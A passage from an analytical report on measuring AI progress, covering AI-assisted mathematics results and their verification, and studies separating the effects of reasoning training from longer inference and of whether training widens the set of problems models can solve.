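| ICPC World Finals | – | 12/12 (OpenAI), 10/12 (Google), September 2025 | Partly: same problems, but OpenAI combined two models |
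| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.1% (o1) | 26.6% (deep research, February 2025) | No: only the later system could search the web |
| ARC-AGI-2, visual puzzles | 16% (Grok 4, July 2025) | 77% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026) | Yes: the ARC Prize Foundation verified both |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | Roughly: 50 problems, then a corrected set of 43 |
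| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | Yes, with the standard harness |

The gains in the last three rows are many times larger than their sampling errors. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps its test puzzles private, so leaked answers are unlikely to explain the gain on its benchmark. These results reflect a large and real improvement, whatever its cause.

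### Why a full score hides progress

A benchmark is saturated when the top scores are so near the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between models. Two older mathematics tests were already saturated when OpenAI announced o1, and in July 2025 an OpenAI researcher quoted by Willison said the AIME was too.

When a model is already near a benchmark's maximum score, even a large improvement raises its score only slightly. A model that halves its error rate gains 20 points if it starts at 60%, but only one point if it starts at 98%. A few errors in the answer key could hide that one-point gain. FrontierMath Tier 4 already has this problem. In September 2026 OpenAI described an internal model as "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", but its Tier 4 score could be at most 2.4 points higher. A graph of Tier 4 scores would show progress nearly stopping when, by OpenAI's account, it was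 fastest.

Unsolved problems have no maximum score and no answer key to leak, but nobody can say how many minor conjectures equal one famous one. A solved problem is therefore better evidence that an ability is real than of how fast it is growing. Counting how often mathematicians use AI gives a crude trend. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. Some of that rise may come from mathematicians becoming more willing to disclose it.

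### The same checks on unsolved problems

Someone has to check that the problem was unsolved. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten open problems from a list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to a report reposted by SoylentNews, Thomas Bloom, who runs the list, replied that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, finding existing papers that he had missed.

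In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old Erdős conjecture about distances between points. In *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, Marcus relays Bloom's explanation that earlier researchers had mostly believed the conjecture and tried to prove it, while the model kept applying known techniques to find a counterexample. People then picked the argument out of a long transcript and rewrote it.

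The number of failures matters too. On about 1 August, OpenAI announced solutions or major progress on ten long-standing problems, at a cost that Willison (2026) understood to be under $2,000 each. He pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. Ten successes in twelve attempts would suggest a reliable researcher, but if OpenAI had tried a thousand problems, the true cost per success would be a hundred times higher.

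OpenAI's next, much larger claim concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether a smoothly moving fluid can reach infinite speed under these equations, one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI reported in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that its agents had constructed a case where this happens when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The official wording of the problem accepts such a case. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* confirms that the result passed Lean's check, though the accompanying paper is 166 pages long.

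The conditions were very different from those of a student taking an exam. In the successful group, about 10,000 agents ran at once for 88 hours and wrote about 130 billion tokens. OpenAI's staff moved agents from other problems to this one and passed useful ideas between groups. Willison estimated that the wider effort's 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At the same rate, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes alone would cost $6.5 million.

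There was also a question of contamination. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University were working on closely related problems, and OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours of their progress. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's unpublished work. It says that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it cannot rule this out.

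### OpenAI's October manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, sorted into 372 families of related results. This time it disclosed how many problems the model had tried, which was about 4,000 according to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026). That is roughly one family for every eleven problems, though the ratio is imprecise because a family may cover several problems and OpenAI published only what it considered significant. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

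OpenAI told reporters that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it didn't publish the prompts. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who advises treating such claims "as unverified" until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the work. His doubt is about how the model found the proofs, which could be correct regardless of how much help it had.

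The proofs have been checked very unevenly. About 42% of the main results came with a Lean formalisation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. None of the three had a Lean proof. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. An independent panel of mathematicians advised OpenAI on the release but has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

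thezvi argues that the proofs must be mostly sound, because plenty of mathematicians would love to find a mistake and few have turned up. That argument gets stronger with time, but it was weak in the first weeks, when hardly anyone could have read much of the collection. Sutherland's expectation seems about right: most of the results will prove correct or repairable, and some of those without a Lean proof will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

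### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had developed with Anthropic's Claude over about six weeks. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, whose zeros control how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that every zero has real part 1/2, apart from the known zeros at the negative even integers. One of OpenAI's October manuscripts had claimed a much weaker result, that no zero has a real part above 7/8.

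Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional paper. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks each step against basic logical axioms. Programmers have written independent versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to occur in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

Several groups verified the proof. On 21 November the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's main mathematics library, certified the statement and proof of the classical hypothesis. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they used several checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept a false argument. Sutherland kept a public record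 of the tests. By 22 November, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, all 175,187 files had compiled, the five central theorems depended only on the three standard axioms, and a rebuild on an isolated machine had reproduced the exported proof exactly. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

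A valid proof of the wrong statement would still pass all these tests. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, gave this warning in a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. Before the certification, he had put the chance that the proof was correct at 98% or 99%. The risk is small here because Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. People with no stake in the proof had therefore set the question in advance, as examiners do.

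Mathematicians don't yet understand the proof. Alpöge admits he doesn't follow all of it, and Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof in that state. There is now a shorter version of about 76,000 lines. thezvi credits it to Anthropic's use of Claude, while Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, credits a team of mathematicians. The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award its prize, which requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

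The proof is a limited measure of Claude's ability because it was joint work. Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and by his account Claude then went beyond his own command of some of the mathematics. Claude did not solve the problem alone, but a merely competent assistant could not have done its share.

### Claims that checkers have only partly covered

Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture that some polynomials are easy to define but impossible to compute efficiently. Three independent checkers accepted Anthropic's version, but Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) found no documented review by human experts.

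OpenAI's claim about matrix multiplication, published on 24 November, needs more care. The number of operations needed to multiply two grids of numbers with $n$ rows and columns grows roughly as a power of $n$. The textbook method has an exponent of 3, and by 2024 mathematicians had brought it down to about 2.37. OpenAI's model reached 2.25 in October, and OpenAI now claims to have a proof that no method can do better. The paper covers methods that use division, but the Russian article *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) points out that the Lean proof does not. The theorem that has been checked is therefore narrower than the one OpenAI announced. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims the best exponent is 2. If both claims concern the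 same kind of computation, at least one is wrong.

Two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, then noticed that one step of the same paper appears to settle a question about the size of logic circuits that had been open since the early 1970s. OpenAI had not announced this result. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that the step has not yet been fully verified, and Zamir said it was unclear whether anyone at OpenAI had noticed its importance before publication.

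## Separating the effect of training from the effect of longer thinking

In the AIME comparison OpenAI used to present o1, o1 and GPT-4o each had one attempt per problem, but o1 used more compute per attempt. OpenAI ran it at its highest inference-compute setting, an option GPT-4o didn't have. Reasoning training improves a model's answers at any given length, and it also leads the model to write much longer answers, which improves them further. A headline score combines these two effects, even though the developer pays for training once and somebody pays for the extra tokens every time the model answers.

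### Reading both effects off one graph

One way to separate the two effects is to plot the trained model's score against the number of tokens it uses, at several thinking budgets. The token axis should be logarithmic, so that every tenfold increase takes up the same width. The base model goes on the same graph as a single point, at its own score and token count. The vertical distance from that point up to the trained model's curve is the training effect, because both models use the same number of tokens there. The rise in score along the curve from there to the trained model's full thinking length is the effect of longer thinking.

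Suppose a base model scores 40% with answers of about 1,000 tokens. After reasoning training, it scores 46% at that length and gains 6 points each time the answer length doubles, so it reaches 76% at 32,000 tokens. Of the 36-point gain, 6 points come from training and 30 from longer thinking, so training accounts for a sixth of the gain.

Now suppose that someone also makes the base model spend 32,000 tokens on each problem, by having it write 32 answers and taking a majority vote, and that this raises its score to 50%:

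| | 1,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40% | 50% |
| After reasoning training | 46% | 76% |

If the extra tokens are added first and the training second, thinking adds 10 points and training adds 26, or 72% of the gain. Both splits are arithmetically correct. They differ because 20 of the 36 points appear only when the model has both the training and the extra tokens, and any division into two shares has to assign those points to one side. The usual method assigns them all to thinking, because it measures the effect of training at the base model's short length.

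### Two readings of the same Claude models

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, made a graph of this kind for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in October 2025 and used it again the next month in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*. The scores and token counts came from Epoch AI's benchmark runs. Anthropic hasn't said exactly which model it started from, so Ord assumed that it was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He found that longer thinking accounted for most of the gain on all three tests he examined:

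| Test | Training effect | Thinking effect | Share from thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond, advanced science questions | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of the AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The last row probably understates the effect of training. The base model scored so low on the mock AIME that the trained model's curve must flatten out in that region, but the estimate uses a straight line. Ord acknowledged this, but judged that longer thinking would still have a much larger effect than training with any sensible curve. The difference in cost was even more lopsided than the difference in points. He estimated that the first reasoning models cost about 1% more to train than their base models, while the longest chains of thought made each answer about 30 times as expensive.

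Epoch AI had looked at the same pair of Claude models earlier in 2025 and found a roughly even split. Its researchers were measuring the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have had to increase pretraining compute to get the same improvement without reasoning training. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores within one family of models, used it to find the compute that matched the reasoning model's score, and divided that by the compute used to train the ordinary model. The gain was about 9 for o1 over GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond. It varied widely across the other pairs and tests, with a central estimate of around 10, although the reasoning models had probably used less than 20% more training compute than their predecessors.

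Epoch AI divided the gain using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose extended thinking can be switched off. It counted the improvement from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off as the effect of training, and the rest as the effect of thinking. These factors multiply, so an even split of a tenfold gain means a factor of about 3.2 from each. But even with thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI's method attributes the benefit of those extra tokens to training, while Ord's attributes it to thinking. The shares also depend on whether the gain is measured in equivalent compute or percentage points. The two results are therefore compatible, and Ord's is closer to a comparison at equal output length.

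The estimate of 10 is rough for other reasons too. Epoch AI had few models to fit its curves to, and had to guess which ordinary model o3 was built on. It also ignored improvements in pretraining methods over the same period, so it thinks it may have underestimated the gain. Even so, a factor of 10 is a large effect, and Epoch AI considers it plausibly larger, on these tests, than the effect of the transformer, the design nearly all current language models use.

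### Ord's reading of the o1 charts

The Claude graph covers only the first, small amount of reasoning training. To estimate the effect of larger amounts, Ord used two charts from OpenAI's announcement of o1, which plot the model's AIME accuracy against reinforcement learning compute and against inference compute. OpenAI had removed the numbers from both compute axes, but a later version restored them in relative form, showing that each axis covers a factor of about 100. Over that range, accuracy rose from roughly 33% to 66% with more training and from roughly 20% to 80% with more inference. Ord concluded that the training line is half as steep, which would mean that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute.

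His rule follows from a short formula. If a hundredfold increase in training compute produces a gain of $g_T$, and a hundredfold increase in inference compute produces $g_I$, the training factor that matches the inference gain is

$$F=100^{\,g_I/g_T}$$

With gains of 60 and 33 points, $F$ is about 4,300 instead of 10,000. But percentage points may be the wrong unit, since they understate progress near 0% or 100%. On the log-odds scale, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which corrects for this, the gains are 2.77 and 1.37 and $F$ is about 11,000, close to Ord's round number. The estimate is still sensitive to small changes in the gains, because their ratio is an exponent. If the gain from training had been 40 points instead of 33, $F$ would be 1,000.

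OpenAI published another chart when it launched o3. In it, accuracy rises from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement-learning compute grows by a factor of 10,000, which is close to what Ord's rule predicts. This comparison works only if the chart's axis shows reinforcement-learning compute alone, and Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* gives a good reason to think it does. If the axis showed total compute, the points on the left would be versions of o1 with most of their pretraining missing, and OpenAI is unlikely to have trained a whole series of those. But three of the chart's four tenfold steps belong to o1, so it adds only a little independent evidence.

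Ord also compared models at equal scores. o3, which had roughly ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, needed about a third as many tokens to do equally well. This again fits the rule, under which ten times the training should improve scores about as much as three times the inference. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on a test of software repairs and on GPQA Diamond. This comparison is weaker evidence because OpenAI hasn't said how much reinforcement learning GPT-5 had. The result fits the rule if GPT-5 had ten times as much as o3, but a different amount, or other improvements to the model, could also have produced it.

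Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that this evidence is thin. The slopes come from a handful of points on one company's charts, and a better training recipe could change them. In one academic study, which used far less compute than o1's training, an improved recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO. Doubling the training slope in OpenAI's chart would make it match the inference slope. The training slope may also partly reflect how a run uses its compute. When answers lengthen during training, as R1-Zero's did, later steps use more compute than early ones. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps, 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps, and the line looks half as steep as it would with answers of constant length.

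Ord's most pessimistic figure also relies on two older studies, one of them about board games, which suggest that 100 times more pretraining improves performance about as much as 1,000 times more inference. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used roughly 100 times more pretraining, so by his rule, a step of that size through reinforcement learning alone would take 1,000,000 times more of it. The uncertain exponent matters even more here, since the 40-point reading lowers that figure to about 32,000.

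His point about budgets doesn't depend on these exact factors. When reinforcement learning used 1% as much compute as pretraining, developers could increase it tenfold and add only 9% to the total cost of training. xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4 suggested that the two used equal amounts of compute by July 2025. Another tenfold increase from that point would make training 5.5 times as expensive overall.

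### Comparisons under one token limit

Outsiders can't run the frontier developers' base models, but they can test open models before and after training. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's small Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, without any supervised fine-tuning. They gave both versions 120 AIME problems and a limit of 8,192 tokens per answer. Single-attempt accuracy rose from 10.0% to 19.3%, but the average answer also doubled in length, from 3,248 tokens to 6,504. The nine-point gain therefore still includes the benefit of longer answers, even though both versions had the same limit.

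In a further experiment, the researchers had the base model write the answers but inserted the trained model's choice wherever the two models disagreed on the most likely next token, which happened at about 4% of positions. Accuracy rose to 18.4%, nearly the whole gain from training, and the answers lengthened to 6,217 tokens. The same few substitutions made the answers both more accurate and longer, so it may not be possible to fully separate the effect of training from the effect of longer thinking.

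Spending more compute on the base model without those choices did much less. Zhang and colleagues tried power sampling, which repeatedly rewrites parts of an answer, favouring text the model gives a high probability. It added 2.4 to 3.5 points on MATH-500, a set of easier problems, but brought no consistent gain on the AIME. This supports the main objection to crediting longer thinking with most of the improvement, which is that long thinking is productive largely because of the training. Ord accepts this, but claims that the benefit of training mostly reaches users through longer and more expensive answers. A single experiment on a small model can't establish how much of the improvement comes from each, and *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (2026) cautions that a comparison at one budget may not hold at another.

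Long chains of thought can also help during training. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) trained models on mathematics with different limits on answer length, then tested them all with a limit of 4,096 tokens. Raising the training limit above 256 tokens brought no clear improvement on problems like those in the training set, but accuracy on other kinds of problems kept rising. Longer thinking during training had apparently improved the models' parameters, and the decomposition counts that improvement as an effect of training. However, the models trained with longer limits may have used more of the 4,096 tokens, so this comparison has the same weakness as comparing models under an equal limit on the AIME.

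For frontier models, the nearest substitute is to compare successive released models over the same range of token budgets. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared three generations of Claude Opus and three of GPT-5. All were given the same software and a maximum of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, depending on the benchmark. The newer models usually did better at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. AISI had seen a similar pattern on its private cybersecurity tasks, where newer models kept improving at budgets where older ones gained little.

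More tokens therefore can't explain all the progress between generations. The difference at the same token budget can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone either, because the newer products may also have had better pretraining, and half the runs told the model whether each submitted answer was correct. Still, the result shows a weakness in testing only at a low budget, since such a test will miss most of the effect of training if training mainly makes long thinking more productive.

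Readers can also easily mistake the effect of a higher thinking setting for a better model. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, scores each thinking level of a model separately. Raising the level from low to high improved the scores of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and several other models by about as much as the gap between two different frontier models. GPT-5.4 Pro gained almost nothing from a further increase in thinking level.

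### How long the extra cost lasts

Even if a new ability needs a great many tokens at first, its cost falls over time. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score in December. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold, equivalent to about fivefold over a full year. Epoch AI estimates that, in general, the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Costs fall because developers distil large models into smaller ones, models learn to reason more concisely, and chips improve.

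Estimates of this rate differ a lot between tasks and methods. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the yearly fall was 24.5-fold on MATH-500 but only 3.2-fold on the 2024 AIME, and Epoch AI put the fall in the price of AI at 13-fold a year in a September 2026 headline. Some of the decline may be illusory, because distilled models tend to do especially well on benchmarks and to be more brittle elsewhere, as Epoch AI points out.

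Falling prices only partly address Ord's argument, because they apply to abilities that already exist. If the price of a given ability falls tenfold in a year, but the newest abilities need ten times as much inference as last year's, people who want the best performance pay as much as before.

Whether that is a problem depends on what the extra tokens are for. Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, argues that the useful measure is the cost of AI work as a share of what a human would charge. If an agent does a task for $10 that a human would do for $100, and its successor does a $1,000 task for $100, the cost has risen tenfold but the share is still 10%. Only a rise in the share uses up the agent's cost advantage over humans, which will eventually run out. Longer tasks normally take more tokens. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute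 finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that, across 289 software and cybersecurity tasks, token use rose with the time a human expert would need.

Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 consisted of doing larger tasks at a similar share of human cost, and he illustrated the idea with graphs of made-up data. Ord replied with curves from METR's tests. The curves for successive OpenAI models cross, so newer models aren't cheaper at every task length. Greenblatt answered that METR had made those curves by cutting off agents partway through runs with larger budgets, and that an agent that planned for a small budget could do better. Ord conceded the point. Settling the question would take runs designed for low budgets from the start, and neither had that data.

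The important difference for security is that anyone with money can raise a model's inference budget after its release, whereas a gain from training arrives only with a new model. The Decoder reports that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, such as by testing an exploit. A safety test that stops at one million tokens per task therefore gives little assurance about what the same model can do with a hundred million. If an attack took $50,000 in tokens when a model was released, a well-funded state could pay for it immediately, and if the price fell tenfold a year, a petty criminal could do it for $500 two years later. McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to report results across a wide range of budgets, including the low ones that matter for less wealthy attackers.

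## Testing whether training adds abilities and whether they transfer

DeepSeek-V3-Base seldom solved AIME problems, but reasoning training turned it into R1-Zero, which usually did. The training may have taught the model new ways to solve problems, or it may only have made the model choose more reliably those it already had but used too rarely. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, changing about 4% of a base model's tokens reproduced nearly the whole gain from training, which suggests that better choices account for much of the gain. But some of those choices may have led to solutions that the base model would almost never have found.

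Whether reasoning training adds new abilities affects how far the method can go. If it only brings out abilities from pretraining, its gains will run out once the model reliably does everything its base model could do occasionally. Further progress would then need better base models.

### Counting the problems a model can ever solve

To test whether training adds abilities, researchers compare a model's pass@k, the share of problems it solves in at least one of k attempts, before and after training. Pass@1 measures how reliably the model solves problems, while pass@1,000 measures how many it can solve at least occasionally, which researchers call coverage.

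Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. Its pass@1 is 5%, and its pass@64 is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or 96%. After training, the model has a 90% chance per attempt of solving any of 60% of the problems, but it can no longer solve the other 40%. Its pass@1 rises to 54%, more than ten times the base model's, while its pass@64 falls to 60%. The trained model's pass rate is higher than the base model's for up to 17 attempts and lower from 18 onwards.

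Testers usually draw a large number $n$ of answers to each problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

before averaging over problems. If three of 1,024 answers are correct, for example, that problem's pass@256 is 58%.

A score of zero doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model gives every possible text some probability, so "unable" can only mean "unlikely to succeed within this many attempts". After 1,024 failures, a tester can be fairly confident only that the success rate is below about 0.3%. Lucky guesses can also make a model look more capable than it is. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. The science questions in GPQA Diamond have four options each, so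 16 random guesses would nearly always include the right one.

### Where base models overtake trained ones

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues made the best-known case that training makes models more reliable without adding new abilities. For mathematics, they compared four Qwen2.5 models and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with versions that had undergone reinforcement learning but no supervised fine-tuning, using six benchmarks that ranged from grade-school problems to the AIME. They also tested programming and questions about images, where the starting models had already had some fine-tuning.

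The trained models solved more problems than the base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a benchmark that includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version with 128 attempts. As training continued, single-attempt accuracy kept rising, but the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts fell.

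Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind rare successes to check for lucky guesses. The base model solved 25 of the grade-school problems in some attempts but less than 5% of the time, and for 24 of them at least one attempt had sound reasoning. The same was true of five out of six problems on the 2024 AIME, leaving out one unclear case. They concluded that the trained models' reasoning comes from the base model and stays within its limits. They found that distillation can go beyond those limits, because a stronger teacher can pass on reasoning that the student didn't have.

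Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that the usual count gives base models too much credit for guesses, so they counted an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct. Their main comparison used Qwen2.5-32B and a version trained with DAPO, a public variant of GRPO, and a smaller model judged each chain of thought several times. By the usual count, the base model again matched or beat the trained model at large k. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model led on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more persuasive because that contest came out after the base model's training data ended. On Minerva, though, training brought no improvement.

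They also explain why rewarding the final answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose that a fifth of attempts use sound reasoning, and that 90% of those reach the right answer, compared with 10% of the flawed ones. The average GRPO advantage is then +1.46 for a sound attempt and −0.36 for a flawed one, so training favours sound reasoning without anyone checking it. In the researchers' own training run, however, a substantial share of the model's correct answers to the easier training questions still rested on flawed reasoning, even after it had learned to answer most of those questions correctly.

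This objection weakens the AIME evidence for the reliability view but doesn't overturn it. The objection rests mainly on one pair of models and an 8-billion-parameter judge, which may favour the style of reasoning that trained models produce. It also doesn't apply to the programming results, where Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern, because a program can hardly pass a full set of tests by luck.

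### Longer training

The training runs in these comparisons may also have been too short. In the ProRL project, Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer and reported wider coverage. Wu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on ProRL, including Liu, then tested ProRL's models question by question, with up to 16,384 attempts on some tasks.

For the later ProRL model, the base and trained versions both solved 2,388 questions. The trained version alone solved another 48, the base version alone solved another 175, and neither solved the remaining 793. Coverage therefore fell from about 75% to 72%. All eight trained models in the comparison lost more questions than they gained, although some of the differences were small enough to be chance. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, for example, lost 23 and gained 16.

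These results partly support the reliability view, but the loss of coverage is much smaller than in the invented example above. Trained models with 7 to 14 billion parameters could still solve 97% to 99% of the questions that their starting models could solve. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but the starting and trained models both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. ProRL started from a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which already had reasoning training, so the experiment can't show what reinforcement learning adds to a purely pretrained model.

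### Wider coverage on one task, narrower on another

Cheng and colleagues found both effects in October 2026. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, then drew 1,024 answers to every test question before and after training. The percentages changed as follows:

| Test | Qwen, pass@1 | Qwen, pass@1024 | Gemma, pass@1 | Gemma, pass@1024 |
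|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 73 → 87 | 98 → 97 | 81 → 83 | 95 → 94 |
| AIME 2024 | 16 → 33 | 90 → 83 | 24 → 28 | 80 → 77 |
| AIME 2025 | 12 → 24 | 77 → 83 | 18 → 21 | 67 → 60 |
| CodeContests, programming | 20 → 26 | 63 → 64 | 23 → 21 | 56 → 55 |
| BoxNet, planning | 4 → 10 | 34 → 51 | 9 → 7 | 16 → 30 |

Coverage fell in five of the six mathematics comparisons, but chance could easily have produced some of the changes. Qwen's fall on the 2024 AIME comes from two problems, one of which the base model solved in three of 1,024 attempts and the other in only one. Its rise on the 2025 AIME comes from two other problems, one of which the trained model solved only once.

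The BoxNet gains are more solid. The task is to plan how to move coloured boxes to their targets, sometimes through an intermediate square. Gemma failed one problem in all 1,024 attempts before training and solved it 749 times afterwards. Across the benchmark, Gemma succeeded less often but on more problems, so its pass@1 fell while its pass@1024 nearly doubled.

Training can evidently also make a model stop finding some solutions in practice while it starts finding others, even within one benchmark. The researchers trained another version of Qwen on the mathematics problems plus 5,000 programming problems. On one CodeContests question, the base model had written a correct program in 375 of 1,024 attempts, but every program the trained version wrote ran too slowly to pass. On another question, successes rose from zero to 74.

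### Choosing among strategies

Cheng and colleagues had Qwen answer 240 questions 16 times each, before and after mathematics training. A language model sorted the answers by strategy, such as simplifying a formula or searching through every case. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. On one programming question, the base model used binary search in half its answers, and the trained model used it in all of them.

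The trained model used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question in 12.7% of its answers. That figure doesn't measure how often training produced a new strategy, because 16 answers are too few to show every strategy the base model uses. A strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in any of the 16. A second batch of base-model answers would also contain some strategies missing from the first.

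The researchers explain their results with a mathematical model in which a language model picks a strategy and then carries it out. Training favours the strategies that worked on similar training problems, while keeping the base model's relative preferences among them. Suppose that on a new problem the base model picks method A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and that B and C have earned rewards on similar problems while A has not. In the extreme case, training eliminates A and leaves B and C at 75% and 25%. The chance of choosing correctly then rises from 10% to 25% if only C solves the new problem, but falls from 60% to zero if only A does.

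This can widen coverage without any new strategy. If training raises the chance of picking a useful method from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the chance that the method appears at least once in 1,024 attempts rises from about 10% to nearly 100%. So the wider coverage on BoxNet doesn't prove that Qwen or Gemma learned a new way to plan. The mathematics can't prove the opposite either, because it assumes a fixed set of strategies from the start. We also can't infer much from it about long solutions that combine familiar steps in an unfamiliar order, which many people would call a new ability.

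### From mathematics to other fields

Coverage concerns which problems of a given kind a model can solve. Transfer concerns whether training on one kind improves performance on another. After the same mathematics training, the two models often moved in opposite directions:

| Test | Qwen (%) | Gemma (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| ACPBench, planning | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
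| GPQA Diamond, science | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ToolUse, calling software tools | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| WildGuardTest, refusing harmful requests | 74.0 → 66.3 | 77.1 → 75.9 |

Some of these losses look like bad habits rather than lost knowledge. In one ToolUse question, the base version of Qwen made the correct request for facts about axolotls and stopped. The trained version made the same request, but then invented the rest of the interaction and repeated the request, which made its answer wrong. Some gains may be equally superficial, since a pretrained model often loses marks for answering in the wrong format.

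The version with 5,000 added programming problems provides better evidence of transfer, because practice at programming apparently helped it with mathematics. After the same number of training steps, it scored 46.2% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 33.1% for the version trained only on mathematics.

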